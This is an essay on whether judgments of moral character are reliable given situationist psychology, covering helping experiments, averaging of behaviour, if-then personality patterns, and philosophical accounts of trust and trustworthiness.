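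So an observer who can't find a steady aim behind someone's behaviour may have been looking for the wrong one. This helps explain cases in which the situation changes what the person stands to gain or lose, such as the seminary students who hurried past a man in distress. The dime in the telephone booth is harder to explain, because a caller who finds one has no more to gain by picking up a stranger's papers than a caller who doesn't. She might, however, help because she wants to prolong her good mood. Westra writes in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* that the philosopher Christian Miller counts this among the less than virtuous motives for helping. If Miller is right, the callers' behaviour was more consistent than it looked, though their motives were somewhat less kind.

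Psychologists have studied how ordinary people judge others from little information, usually by giving them short stories and asking for ratings. People sometimes treat the less wrong of two acts as stronger evidence of bad character. In work by Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier (2014) that Westra describes, people thought it worse to hit a colleague in anger than to mutter a racial slur about one, but took the slur as the stronger sign of bad character. *Deconstructing moral character judgments* (Hartman, Blakey and Gray, 2021) reports that people similarly consider beating one's wife a worse act than beating a cat, but judge the man who beats the cat to be the worse person.

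Observers also judge motive by how quickly a person decides. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) described men who found a wallet full of cash and either kept or returned it, at once or after long thought. People thought better of a man who returned it quickly than of one who hesitated first, and worse of a man who kept it quickly. They took speed as a sign that the man was certain and had no competing motives. Hartman and colleagues qualify this with later research. Observers are more lenient towards someone who does wrong on impulse if they think he would feel guilty, and slowness can count in a person's favour when he is torn between two moral demands, such as honesty and kindness.

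When a person's motives conflict, observers tend to see the better ones as more truly the person's own. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. These judgments also depended on the observers' own values, so two observers with different values could disagree about who the same person really was.

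Finally, people seem to change their minds more easily about bad people than about good ones. In experiments that Siegel, Mathys, Rutledge and Crockett published in 2018, participants predicted the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. One stranger was willing to give shocks for less money than the other. After each prediction the participants learned what the stranger had chosen, and from time to time they rated how nasty or nice he was and how sure they were of that rating. They were less sure about the harsher stranger and revised their view of him faster.

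### Which of these inferences are reliable

The inference from rare acts has a good basis, as the example of kicking a dog for pleasure showed. But an act can be strange without being informative. Hartman and colleagues criticise research on "impure" acts, such as sex with dead animals, because the examples are so bizarre that one can't tell whether people are reacting to impurity or to oddity. Wife-beaters have already harmed a person, and ratings of stories can't show whether cat-beaters go on to do more harm to people than wife-beaters do. That would require evidence of what both groups do later.

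The speed of a decision is a weaker clue, because people also decide quickly when they have faced the same choice many times. Anna might hand in a wallet immediately because she deals with lost property on the ward every week. Someone who decides slowly might be tempted, or might just be in an unfamiliar situation. So speed is some evidence of an undivided motive if the observer knows how practised the person is.

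The belief in a good true self looks much more like bias. If observers with opposite values each see their own values in the same man's true self, at least one of them is wrong about him. This should make us a little suspicious of the standard reaction to Huckleberry Finn, since readers who hate slavery may take his concern for Jim as the real Huck simply because they approve of it. Arpaly's argument doesn't depend entirely on that reaction, because she also gives reasons for thinking his concern is the stronger one. Her verdict on Goebbels also goes against the bias, which would favor seeing him as kind underneath.

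Observers also infer motive from harm, which threatens Strawson's account of how resentment should work. According to Hartman and colleagues, people tend to infer bad intentions when an act has bad side effects, and to associate a victim's suffering with cruelty in whoever caused it. If someone thinks you meant him harm because it hurt, and resents you for that, he resents you because of the pain. Any excuse then has to overcome a judgment caused by the injury itself. The same review lists more obvious errors. People judge wide-faced men to be less moral and baby-faced people to be more moral, and they favour members of their own group.

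It may be reasonable to hold a bad first impression loosely, as Siegel and colleagues' participants did. Most people don't hurt strangers for small sums, so an impression that somebody is cruel is more likely to be mistaken than an impression that he is decent. This result seems to conflict with another finding in Hartman and colleagues' review, that people need to do more good to seem good than bad to seem bad. But the tasks differ, since Siegel's participants watched one person make many choices and corrected their impressions as they went, which someone who hears a single story about a stranger can't do. Observers can also attribute too much of what a person does to character and too little to the situation, a tendency psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Westra thinks this error does less harm than people suppose because observers revise their judgments as they learn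 more, but that argument concerns judgments based on many acts rather than one.

### Influences that nobody notices

If finding a dime or being late can decide whether someone helps, perhaps she isn't to blame when she doesn't. Nelkin (2005), in *Freedom, responsibility and the challenge of situationism*, thinks the situationist experiments matter to responsibility mainly because they should make us wonder whether we regularly act with the capacities that responsible people need, such as the capacity to recognize and respond to reasons for acting. Nelkin thinks the question of whether people have character traits matters less.

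The philosopher David Brink holds that people are responsible if they can recognise and respond to reasons and have a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This view is fairly reassuring because, although the experiments show that people often fail to use these capacities, someone who fails to use a capacity may still have it. For example, a pianist who plays a wrong note because the audience is coughing still has the ability to play the piece.

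This is convincing in the case of the telephone booths. Callers who found no dime were in an ordinary situation and had only missed a small piece of luck. Not having been cheered up first is no excuse for failing to help. Callers who found a dime and helped deserve some credit, because they were probably responding to the woman's need, but less than if they would have helped anyway. In Arpaly's terms, they were fair-weather helpers.

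Hurry is a harder case because it can work in two ways. A student who was so preoccupied that he never saw the man in the doorway has something like Strawson's excuse, "He didn't know", though it is imperfect because people notice more of what they care about. A student who saw the man and decided that he had no time gave more weight to being punctual than to a stranger's distress. That shows some indifference, though less than if he had walked past with time to spare. Neither student is excused by not knowing how strongly hurry affects people. The excuse covers not knowing what one is doing to somebody, and a student could know that without knowing any psychology.

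We can't tell from a low rate of helping whether people were able to help. Some students in a great hurry did offer help, so hurry didn't make helping impossible for everyone, but this doesn't show that each of the others could have helped. When almost nobody resists a pressure, as in some versions of Milgram's experiment, it is reasonable to think that resisting was very hard and to blame people less. Most of us would still blame Milgram's participants somewhat, because they could hear the screams.

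Situationists often advise people to manage their circumstances instead of trying to improve their characters. Kleingeld points out that this advice presupposes people who can think about their reasons and act on them, a kind of agency that situationists regard as unrealistic. People who know how their circumstances affect them can also be blamed for not managing them, like a driver who knows he is prone to seizures and drives anyway. If Anna has noticed that she is sharp with her husband whenever she comes straight home from a late shift, she can sit in the car for ten minutes first, and he can fairly complain if she never tries it.

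## Judging by the average of many acts

One act is weak evidence of a motive, so people usually watch someone for months or years before judging her. Anna's colleagues think she means well because they have worked hundreds of shifts with her. Perhaps their judgment doesn't require any particular act to be typical, as long as her acts are good on average.

Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, argues that even long acquaintance almost never justifies calling someone good, bad or in between. On his view, good people may exist and we may sometimes identify them correctly, but a correct judgment can still be unjustified, just as someone can believe without good reason that a lottery ticket will win and turn out to be right. If he is right, unjustified judgments are very common. When he asked 189 psychology students how often they privately judge someone to be a good or bad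 person, the most frequent answers were "somewhat frequently" and "frequently".

### Why long acquaintance may not be enough

Vranas starts from his earlier conclusion that most people are fragmented, and so neither good nor bad nor in between. Before you know anything about Anna, you should therefore think that she is probably fragmented. What you learn about her should change your mind only if it helps distinguish fragmented people from others. He thinks it hardly ever does, because a person's behaviour in one situation barely predicts her behaviour in a different one.

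He proves part of this for an idealised case in which a person's acts are as independent as coin tosses. A person counts as fragmented if she exceeds one limit for deplorable acts and another for admirable ones, so learning about a single deplorable act makes a difference only if her other acts would have left her exactly at one of the limits. Suppose she faces 10,000 situations and has a 50% chance of acting deplorably in each. By his formula, learning that she did so in one of them raises the probability that she exceeds the limit for deplorable acts by at most 0.4 percentage points.

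Real acts aren't quite that independent, so Vranas turns to studies that measured how people's behaviour in one situation correlates with their behaviour in others:

| Study | What it measured | Average correlation between situations |
|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and May (1928) | Honesty of thousands of schoolchildren on tests of cheating, stealing and so on | .26 |
| Dudycha (1936) | Punctuality of 307 college students for classes, appointments, breakfast, church and so on | .19 |
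| Newcomb (1929) | Introversion and extraversion of 51 "problem boys" | .14 |
| Peake (1982) | Conscientiousness and friendliness of 63 students over ten weeks | .08 and .05 |

A correlation of 1 means that the children's scores on two tests rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together. At .26, children who cheat much more than average steal, as a group, only a little more than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the children in the more honest half on one test will also be in the more honest half on the other, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. The figure for Peake's measures of friendliness would be about 52%.

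Funder and Ozer (1983) objected that psychologists accept correlations of a similar size as evidence that situations matter. They calculated a correlation of .36 between obedience and the experimenter's nearness in Milgram's experiments. Vranas replies that he claims only that knowing someone's personality doesn't let us predict reliably what she will do in unusual situations, not that situations matter more than personality. Latané and Darley, for example, found that traits such as authoritarianism and the need for approval didn't predict who would help in their staged emergencies.

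### When the same situation comes round again

Most of us can predict our friends fairly well, which seems to conflict with such low correlations. Psychologists explain this by distinguishing temporal stability, which is how similarly a person acts when the same kind of situation recurs, from cross-situational consistency, which is how much her standing relative to other people stays the same across different kinds of situations.

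Suppose that, week after week, Anna is one of the most patient nurses on her ward but one of the least patient wives on her street. Someone who knew only how she ranked on the ward would guess badly about how she ranked at home. Vranas thinks we predict our friends well because we keep seeing them in the same few situations, and that we would often mispredict them in others, even if we had known them closely for decades.

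The line between temporal stability and cross-situational consistency depends on how finely one divides situations. Correlations are higher between similar situations, so Vranas counts very similar situations as the same one. His claim then covers only situations that are fairly unlike one another. Even if it is true, Anna's colleagues could still predict how she will treat next week's patients.

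### What averaging adds

*The Stability of Behavior* (1979), by the psychologist Seymour Epstein, gave the standard answer to the low correlations. Nobody would measure intelligence with a single test question, because luck and distraction affect any one answer, and Epstein argued that psychologists shouldn't measure consistency by correlating single acts either. People's average behaviour over a few days often correlates at around .90 with their average over a different few days.

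The Spearman-Brown formula, which is more than a century old, explains why. Suppose any two acts correlate at r. If we average k acts by each person, and then average k different acts by the same people, the two averages correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Hartshorne and May's correlation of .26 and 9 acts, this gives 2.34 / 3.08, or about .76. With 20 acts it gives 5.2 / 5.94, or about .88. Psychologists call this figure the reliability of the average.

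Predicting one new act from an average is much harder. Vranas gives the formula for this too:

√k × r / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

| Acts averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .26 | .26 |
| 9 | .76 | .44 |
| 20 | .88 | .48 |
| 100 | .97 | .50 |

The last column never rises above the square root of r, which is .51 here, however many acts one averages. If scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of people in the kinder half over 20 acts would be in the kinder half over the next 20, but only about 66% would be on the next single act. So Anna's colleagues can be fairly confident about how she will compare with other nurses over the coming year, but not about how she will treat the patient in bed four this afternoon. If "she means well" is a claim about the long run, it can be true even though she is often unkind.

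These numbers are probably too generous. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake point out that the classic studies averaged behaviour over repeated occasions before correlating it, so single acts probably correlate at less than .26. If they correlate at .08, Peake's figure for conscientiousness, an observer would need about 84 acts to reach a reliability of .88, and the average of any number of acts would correlate with the next one at no more than .28.

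### How far an average reaches

Vranas objects that Epstein's comparison with testing assumes what he needs to prove. Measuring a table several times with a bad ruler and averaging the results works because the table has one true length. Opponents of cross-situational consistency think Anna has one level of patience on the ward and another at home, rather than one true level that is measured badly on each occasion.

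The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that every pair of acts correlates equally, though not that a person has a single true level. Vranas imagines averaging people's honesty at school to predict their honesty at parties. If acts in the same kind of setting correlate at .3 and acts in different kinds at .1, the averages of 20 acts from each setting correlate at only .30, and averaging more acts can't raise that above .33. This objection seems largely right. Epstein's own argument was mainly about stability over time, and one week of a person's life usually contains much the same situations as the next. Anna's colleagues can infer a lot about her next hundred shifts from the hundreds they have seen, but much less about her evenings.

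Vranas also cites a later volume by Hartshorne and colleagues, who averaged scores on 23 tests of honesty, five of cooperation, four of inhibition and five of persistence. The correlations between these averages ranged from .05 to .36. These correlations are between different traits, so they are poor evidence that honesty is inconsistent. With a correlation of .26 between honesty tests, an average of 23 of them has a reliability of about .89. The results suggest that a reliably honest child may not be especially cooperative, which is a reason to hesitate to call her good but not to doubt her honesty.

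Small correlations between acts can add up to large differences between people over many situations, which leaves a gap in Vranas's argument. He admits that he can't rigorously extend his theorem from independent acts to nearly independent ones, but says it would be strange if the small difference mattered much. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of behaving badly in each situation. If the acts are independent, everyone ends up behaving badly about half the time. If any two acts correlate at .08, roughly a third of people will behave badly in fewer than 36% or more than 64% of situations. A long record helps to show which people behave badly more often and which less.

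But averaging many acts is better for comparing people than for deciding whether any one of them is good. Someone who acts deplorably in a third of a very long list of situations is still fragmented, even if most people are worse. Vranas gives an example in which 70% of people are indeterminate and 21% are in between, so at most 9% are good. A person could then be better than 80% of people without being good. He compares this to a letter recommending someone as the best philosopher ever to graduate from a department, which need not be impressive if the department is mediocre. His example matters only if "good" means meeting a fixed standard, and people may often just mean "better than most".

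### Traits as distributions of behaviour

The psychologist William Fleeson suggested in 2001 that a trait is a whole distribution of behaviour rather than a fixed level. To find someone's distribution, researchers ask her to carry a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day she rates, from 1 to 7, how well each of five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect) describes what she is doing. They then count how often she acts at each level.

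Fleeson found that the typical person acted at nearly every level of every trait within two or three weeks. Even so, people's averages hardly changed relative to one another from one part of the study to the next, and how much each person varied was fairly stable too. So a very extraverted person often behaves like an introvert, but less often than an introvert does.

Suppose Anna's agreeableness ratings average 5, a colleague's average 4, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. At a randomly chosen moment, there is only about a 68% chance that Anna is the more agreeable of the two. Over 30 such moments each, there is a more than 99% chance that her average is higher. Someone who saw them both on a bad day could easily misjudge which of them is more agreeable, but would probably get it right after working with them for a month.

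On this view, Anna can snap at her husband without contradicting her character, because the snap falls within her distribution. This makes "kind" easier to defend as a description of her but also less informative, since almost any single act is compatible with almost any character. Participants in the studies rated their own behaviour, so some of the stability may come from a steady self-image. They were also living their normal lives, so the studies can't show whether a person's distribution would stay the same through a war, a divorce or a new job.

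### Order inside the inconsistency

An average also discards information about when a person is kind and when she isn't. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare a person's average behaviour to climate and her behaviour in particular situations to weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only averages would never learn to forecast a storm. Mischel and Shoda propose looking for "if... then..." patterns, such as "if an adult criticises him, then he shouts".

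To test whether such patterns last, Shoda, Mischel and Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked him, when another child approached him in a friendly way, and when an adult praised him, warned him or gave him time out. They scored each child against the norm for each situation, so that a child didn't seem inconsistent just because everyone is angrier when teased than when praised. Then they split the observations into two sets and checked whether each child showed the same pattern in both.

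One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. His pattern in one set of observations correlated at .89 with his pattern in the other. Another child was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and not particularly aggressive when adults warned him. His patterns in the two sets correlated at .49. Averaging each boy's behaviour would miss what was most distinctive about him.

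The average correlation between the two sets was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. It would be about zero if the variation were just noise, so some of the children's apparent inconsistency was a stable pattern. But the evidence is weakest for friendly or helpful talk, which matters most in judging that someone means well, and all of the evidence comes from one summer in one camp.

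Measurements of adults support the same conclusion. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* analysed 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people. A person's pattern of use across apps on one day resembled her own pattern on other days much more than it resembled other people's. A statistical model trained on six days of data could identify the right person 35.8% of the time from how often she opened each app, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that people have stable habits, though habits such as how often someone opens a weather app have little to do with morals.

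These if-then patterns may also explain why people feel consistent when psychologists can't find the consistency. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed Peake's data on students' conscientiousness. The students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation of nearly .5, compared with almost zero for the others. Biesanz, West and Graziano cite substantial evidence that how closely people's ratings of themselves agree with other people's ratings of them depends partly on how consistent they say they are.

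A stable pattern of behavior can be a bad one, as when a manager is reliably charming to his superiors and cruel to his staff. The pattern is still evidence of what he cares about, as it was for the politician who helps only when cameras are present. If Anna snaps at her husband only after a late shift, she is probably tired. He has reason to think worse of her if she snaps just as often but only when nobody else can hear.

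### Whether words like "kind" fit anyone

Christian Miller accepts that people have stable traits, but he thinks the ordinary words for them are mostly wrong. According to Westra, Miller holds that virtues and vices are rare and that most people have mixed traits, which are lasting sets of dispositions that lead to good behaviour in some situations and bad behaviour in others. A person with a mixed helping trait might help when she feels guilty or wants to stay in a good mood, but not when she fears embarrassing herself.

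By Miller's standard, a compassionate person typically tries to help when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort. He thinks most people fail even this test, based on dozens of experiments. Regan, Williams and Sparling (1972) led some people to believe that they had broken a stranger's camera. Of these, 55% then told a shopper that her bag was leaking candy, compared with 15% of people who hadn't just been made to feel guilty. Latané and Rodin (1969) found that 70% of people who were alone went to help someone crying out in pain in the next room, but only 7% of those sitting with an unresponsive stranger did. Westra warns that many of these studies are small by current standards and may not replicate, though he thinks Miller's survey is broad enough to withstand some failed replications.

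Westra replies that if Miller were right, we would disagree about people much more than we do. He imagines doctors who know of two rare diseases but not of a common third one that shares a symptom with each. When they see a patient with the third disease, they will keep giving that patient different diagnoses. In the same way, if most people have mixed traits and we have words only for virtues and vices, one observer would call Anna kind and another would call her cruel.

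People who judge the same person's character agree to a fair degree. In a meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones (2010), different observers' ratings of the same person correlated at .40 for agreeableness and .44 for conscientiousness. The Honesty-Humility scale includes questions such as whether people would be tempted to use counterfeit money if they were sure to get away with it. People's ratings of themselves on this scale correlate at .43 to .54 with ratings by people who know them. Helzer and colleagues (2014) found weaker agreement on single moral traits, at .15 to .42. Agreement was much stronger, at .66 to .73, about which virtues were a person's relative strengths and weaknesses.

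Westra considers whether shared stereotypes could explain this agreement, for instance if everyone expects women to be kind. He answers that agreement rises as observers get to know the person better, and that their ratings predict behaviour. For example, people whom others rate higher on Honesty-Humility share money more fairly in experiments. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect something real about the person. The figures on strengths and weaknesses are less impressive than they look, though, because most people probably have similar profiles, so two observers would agree to some extent even if both simply described an average person.

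A larger problem is that observers can agree about who is kinder without being right that anyone is kind, just as Westra's doctors might agree about which patients are sickest while misdiagnosing all of them. Correlations measure only whether observers rank people in the same order. Miller can accept that some people's mixed traits are better than others'. He denies that most people meet the minimum standard for a virtue, and correlations can't test that.

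Westra's other, more direct answer to this point is that the experiments on helping nearly all involve strangers, whereas we mostly judge people by how they treat those they know. He cites research suggesting that people spend about 60% of their social time with 15 others, and these are the people they drive to the airport and comfort after a bad day. So someone may meet the ordinary standard for compassion even if she often ignores strangers. Westra predicts that people help those they know much more often than experiments with strangers suggest, but he says testing this properly would require measuring compassion in daily life. Clarke (2006), in *The Fundamental Attribution Error and Harman's Case against Character Traits*, similarly doubts that observers overrate character in daily life as much as they seem to in experiments.

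This defence narrows the meaning of the judgment. If "kind" means "kind to the people close to her", calling someone kind is much closer to the local evaluations that Vranas recommends than to a verdict on her whole character. Westra accepts that ordinary judgments of how people treat those outside their circle are probably less reliable. His standard also gives an awkward result for Anna, who is patient with strangers on the ward and short with her husband at home. If kindness is mainly about how we treat those closest to us, her husband's evidence should count for more than her patients'.

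### Rare and serious acts

Averages work badly for acts that hardly ever happen. At the summer camp, only one child was ever physically aggressive after an adult praised him. The camp staff would probably have remembered this longer than any of the behavior that was averaged, but the researchers left that situation out of that part of the analysis because physical aggression varied too little in it to calculate stable patterns.

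Suppose Anna gives 10,000 doses of medicine, 9,999 of them carefully and one with the aim of killing the patient. Any average that counts doses equally will rate her record 99.99% good and rank her among the best nurses in the country. We could give the murder more weight, but to choose the weight we would have to decide how bad the act was, and that requires looking at her intention and motive on that occasion.

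A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vranas points out that in most everyday situations hardly anyone behaves deplorably or admirably, so the acts that observers average are nearly all minor. Suppose a nurse would deliberately harm one patient in 500. If each patient is an independent test, she has about a 14% chance of harming none of the first 1,000, so a clean record that long doesn't rule out that a nurse is like this. We can be confident that patients are safe with Anna mainly because very few nurses want to hurt anyone, and her record adds only a little to that confidence.

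## Trusting people whose conduct varies

Patients take pills from nurses they have never met. A patient who met his nurse, Anna, ten minutes ago has no past conduct of hers to average, and he trusts her with only one task, so her temper at home hardly matters. Inconsistent people may therefore be able to live up to the trust placed in them. But trusting someone also means counting on her when circumstances change, and some philosophers think this requires the consistency that situationists deny people have.

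### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can't always guard the things they care about, such as a stamp collection, so they must leave them in someone else's custody. She distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. If you only rely on a person who fails you, you are disappointed, but if you trust them, they may have betrayed you.

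The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes an example from Katherine Hawley. A colleague always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and you eat the leftovers. You rely on him, but he has no commitment to feed you. Suppose instead that you often eat together, he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you look forward to it. If he then brings nothing and you go hungry, you could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. His habits may be equally regular in both cases, so regularity alone doesn't turn reliance into trust.

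Baier first described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". As she recalls in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she later described it as entrusting something one values to another person's care. On this later account, trust involves a person who trusts, a person she trusts, and something she entrusts to them. The question "Do you trust Anna?" is therefore incomplete, since one might trust Anna with the drug charts but not with the Sunday calls.

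Most philosophers add that trusting someone involves optimism about their competence and commitment. The ward sister thinks Anna can keep the charts accurately and is committed to doing so. The sister could be wrong even with good evidence for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* therefore separates justified trust, which minimises the danger of being wrong, from well-grounded trust, which eliminates it.

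### Whether situationists have to hedge

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency* (D'Cruz, 2015), the philosopher Jason D'Cruz argues that situationists can't trust anyone. He doesn't claim that this makes situationism false, only that its defenders underestimate what accepting it would cost. His argument has three steps:

1. If small, unnoticed changes in circumstances can undo anyone's good conduct, a sensible person will hedge when she depends on others.
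2. Hedging against someone's failure is incompatible with trusting him.
3. Without trust, people also lose their grounds for gratitude, resentment and similar attitudes.

To hedge is to give something up now to protect against a later loss, as an airline does when it buys options on jet fuel. Doris recommends hedging when he advises someone who values fidelity to turn down dinner with a flirtatious colleague. Many people who have never heard of situationism would give the same advice. D'Cruz thinks the situationist has a bigger problem, because she often can't tell in advance which circumstances are dangerous.

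In his main example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised not to eat them. Seth has always been reliable about household entertaining, so a situationist might count on that narrow trait. But he could still eat the macaroons because they are unusually tempting, because his blood sugar is low, or because a guest reminds him of his mother. Neither he nor Ingrid could have listed these conditions beforehand.

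Seth's record already includes such influences, so they are less worrying than they sound. Suppose he has kept his word on 60 similar occasions. His blood sugar, the food and the guests will have varied, and if they often made him break his word, he would have done so at some point. With no failures in 60, Ingrid can be 95% confident that he fails less than about one time in twenty, as long as tonight resembles those occasions. She doesn't need to know what might make him fail. She has more reason to hedge if the situation is new.

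D'Cruz replies that predicting that someone will behave well isn't the same as trusting her. Suppose you employ an au pair whose friends live far away. You believe she would neglect your child if they visited, but you are almost sure they won't. You can be confident that your child is safe, yet you don't trust her. You may think she is just as unlikely to have an aneurysm, but that possibility doesn't reduce your trust, because an aneurysm would excuse her for not looking after the child. Trusting her means expecting that she would look after the child even if circumstances changed, unless the change excused her for not doing so.

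D'Cruz seems right about the au pair, because the imagined visit shows how little weight she gives to the child. It is harder to say how many such changes a trustworthy person must withstand. He says "a wide range", which can't mean all of them, or hardly anyone would be trustworthy. Anna might well give an excessive dose if an unknown doctor ordered it by telephone, as most nurses in one experiment set out to do. A ward sister who suspects this can still trust Anna to keep the drug charts, but shouldn't trust her to stand up to a doctor.

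### Whether a hedge shows distrust

On her way home, Ingrid buys ice cream in case Seth has eaten the macaroons. D'Cruz takes this as good evidence that she doesn't trust him, because she thinks either that his will is weak or that he doesn't care enough about keeping his word.

Even if he is right, her doubt concerns only the macaroons. Anna's mother can stop waiting by the phone on Sundays and still give Anna the keys to her house. D'Cruz accepts that people trust one another in some matters and not in others, and that one can sensibly count on a friend's discretion except when the friend has been drinking. But he thinks situationism is different because it casts doubt on everyone's capacity for consistency, in every matter at once.

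This follows only if the situationist can't tell on which matters she can safely trust people. D'Cruz concedes that if she could know the limits of people's local traits in advance, she could try to arrange her life around them. He objects that situationism would then lose much of what makes it distinctive, and that she couldn't always avoid situations where those traits fail. However, a milder situationism, which says to trust people matter by matter, fits the evidence better. Each person acts fairly consistently when the same kind of situation recurs, and some of the variation between situations follows a stable pattern. So the argument works against an extreme situationism but is much weaker against the milder one.

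Hedging in the same matter need not show distrust either, because the decision to hedge also depends on the stakes. Suppose Ingrid thinks there is a 1% chance that Seth will eat the macaroons, and ice cream as a backup costs £4. If a ruined dessert would be as bad for her as losing £20, buying the ice cream saves her 20p on average, so it isn't worth it. If the guest is a client and she could lose £4,000, it saves her £40 on average, so she should buy it, even though her opinion of Seth is the same. Similarly, a hospital that has a second nurse check every dose isn't accusing Anna of anything, because the rule covers everybody and guards mainly against slips.

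D'Cruz could answer that someone who works out the odds that a friend will let them down has already stopped trusting that friend. But D'Cruz also discusses trust without much optimism. Parents may lend their teenagers the car in the hope of making them more responsible, while believing the teenagers may well misuse it. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. If it is real trust, people can trust someone they are pessimistic about, though it is debatable whether parents who half expected their teenagers to damage the car could feel betrayed if it happened.

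He is more convincing about how constant hedging affects the other person. Someone who knows that others are counting on her has a reason to come through, and a standing backup plan weakens that reason. If Anna's mother arranged for a neighbour to phone every Sunday, Anna's own call would matter less, and she would probably make it less often.

### Whether resentment depends on trust

D'Cruz imagines replacing trust with "s-trust", which is counting on people only in very narrow kinds of situation. If Ingrid only s-trusted Seth and he ate the macaroons, she would be disappointed the way people are by a losing lottery ticket. If he resisted, she would credit his circumstances. She would be taking Strawson's objective attitude towards him, and a consistent situationist would have to take that attitude towards everyone.

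Doris thinks we can keep gratitude and resentment if we judge people's motives instead of their character. D'Cruz answers that this doesn't work for trustworthiness. We can call a single act generous without assuming that the person is usually generous, but it makes no sense to call a single act trustworthy without assuming some lasting reliability. A person can also be trustworthy without ever being tested. D'Cruz seems right, which means that trustworthiness needs more stability than an intention does, even if only in one area of life.

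Someone who trusts nobody can still have reason for resentment. A cyclist who chains up his bicycle guards against every passer-by, but he will still resent the thief who cuts the chain. He resents the thief's indifference to him, and he can do so even if he never expected better. D'Cruz himself says that whether an act is a betrayal doesn't depend on the betrayer's long-standing traits.

Someone who never trusted anyone would lose something narrower but still important. She couldn't feel betrayed, and she would rarely be touched when someone came through for her under pressure. Richard Holton, whom D'Cruz quotes, describes a novice climber who can hold either a rope or her partner's hand and thinks both are equally reliable. Taking the hand instead of the rope brings them a little closer.

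### Three accounts of trustworthiness

Karen Jones remarks in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that philosophers have written a lot about trust and surprisingly little about trustworthiness. Still, most accounts of trust imply a view of what makes someone trustworthy. The three accounts in the table require different kinds of steadiness.

| Account | A trustworthy person | What must stay steady | What may vary |
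|---|---|---|---|
| Russell Hardin | Takes your interests seriously because she wants to keep the relationship going | The value she puts on the relationship | Nearly everything else, including how much she likes you |
| Karen Jones | Treats the fact that you are counting on her as a strong reason to come through | Her response to that reason, and her competence at the task | Her other aims, and how she acts when nobody is counting on her |
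| Katherine Hawley | Keeps her commitments, and avoids taking on ones she can't keep | The match between what she undertakes and what she does | Anything she hasn't undertaken |

Hardin's account fits a mechanic who does honest work because he wants his customers to come back. It allows for a great deal of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why he should be honest with a customer who is moving abroad tomorrow. If he would cheat her, his other customers seem to be relying on his business sense, much as one might rely on the au pair's friends staying away. People also don't always act on their interest in a relationship. Anna would gain from a better relationship with her mother, but she stops phoning by March.

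Jones's account explains how someone can be fickle in private but dependable once others need her. But the person has to notice that someone is counting on her. Anna might not notice, for example, if her mother sits by the phone every Sunday without ever mentioning it.

Hawley's account is probably the most forgiving, because people can adjust their commitments to suit their weaknesses. If Anna says "I'll ring when I can", she breaks no promise by missing a Sunday. *Demoralising Trust* similarly argues that when we trust people, we count on them to keep their commitments and need not assess their moral qualities. The drawback is that someone can avoid letting anyone down by never committing to anything, and then nobody can count on her for much. The account also requires self-knowledge, since Anna has to judge in January what she will manage in March.

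Rachel Cohon and D'Cruz argue in *Promises and Consistency* (2017) that people who believe human beings lack consistency can't make promises in good faith, because they don't believe they can keep them. This seems too strong for promises that someone can take steps to keep. Anna can promise to ring her mother this Sunday, set an alarm, and ask her husband to remind her. The argument does fit her New Year's resolutions. If she has given up by March five years running, promising her mother a whole year of calls with no new plan is close to bad faith.

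### Strangers who agreed to watch a radio

*Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (Moriarty, 1975) describes thefts that researchers staged on Jones Beach in New York in the summer of 1972. In Vranas's account, a woman put her blanket near a sunbather's, switched on a portable radio, and after a couple of minutes asked him to watch her things while she went to the boardwalk. Soon a man picked up the radio and walked quickly away. In a similar experiment in Manhattan cafeterias, a woman asked another diner whether she could leave her suitcase for a few minutes, and a man then took it.

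By Vranas's count, all 10 people on the beach and all 8 in the cafeterias who agreed to watch the victim's belongings ran after the thief and stopped him. When the victim was a man and the thief a woman, 9 out of 10 people on the beach intervened. In the comparison groups, where the victim asked only for a light, 4 of 36 people on the beach and 1 of 8 in the cafeterias stopped the thief.

Later experiments found weaker but still large effects. Vranas cites thefts that Schwarz and colleagues and Shaffer and colleagues staged in university libraries. In the biggest study, Austin's *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft* (1979), someone asked students sitting alone in a corridor, usually reading, to watch some belongings. The table covers only people who agreed.

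| Experiment | Stopped the thief |
|---|---|
| Moriarty, beach and cafeterias | 27 of 28 |
| Schwarz and colleagues | 10 of 10 |
| Shaffer and colleagues | 16 of 24 |
| Shaffer and colleagues, repeated | 12 of 16 |
| Austin | 133 of 176 |

Across these studies, 198 of 254 people (78%) intervened. This is a better estimate than Moriarty's near-perfect result, though it depends heavily on Austin's study. Each study also found that most people did nothing if nobody had asked them. Austin reports that in a pretest a prior verbal commitment was "absolutely necessary" for intervention.

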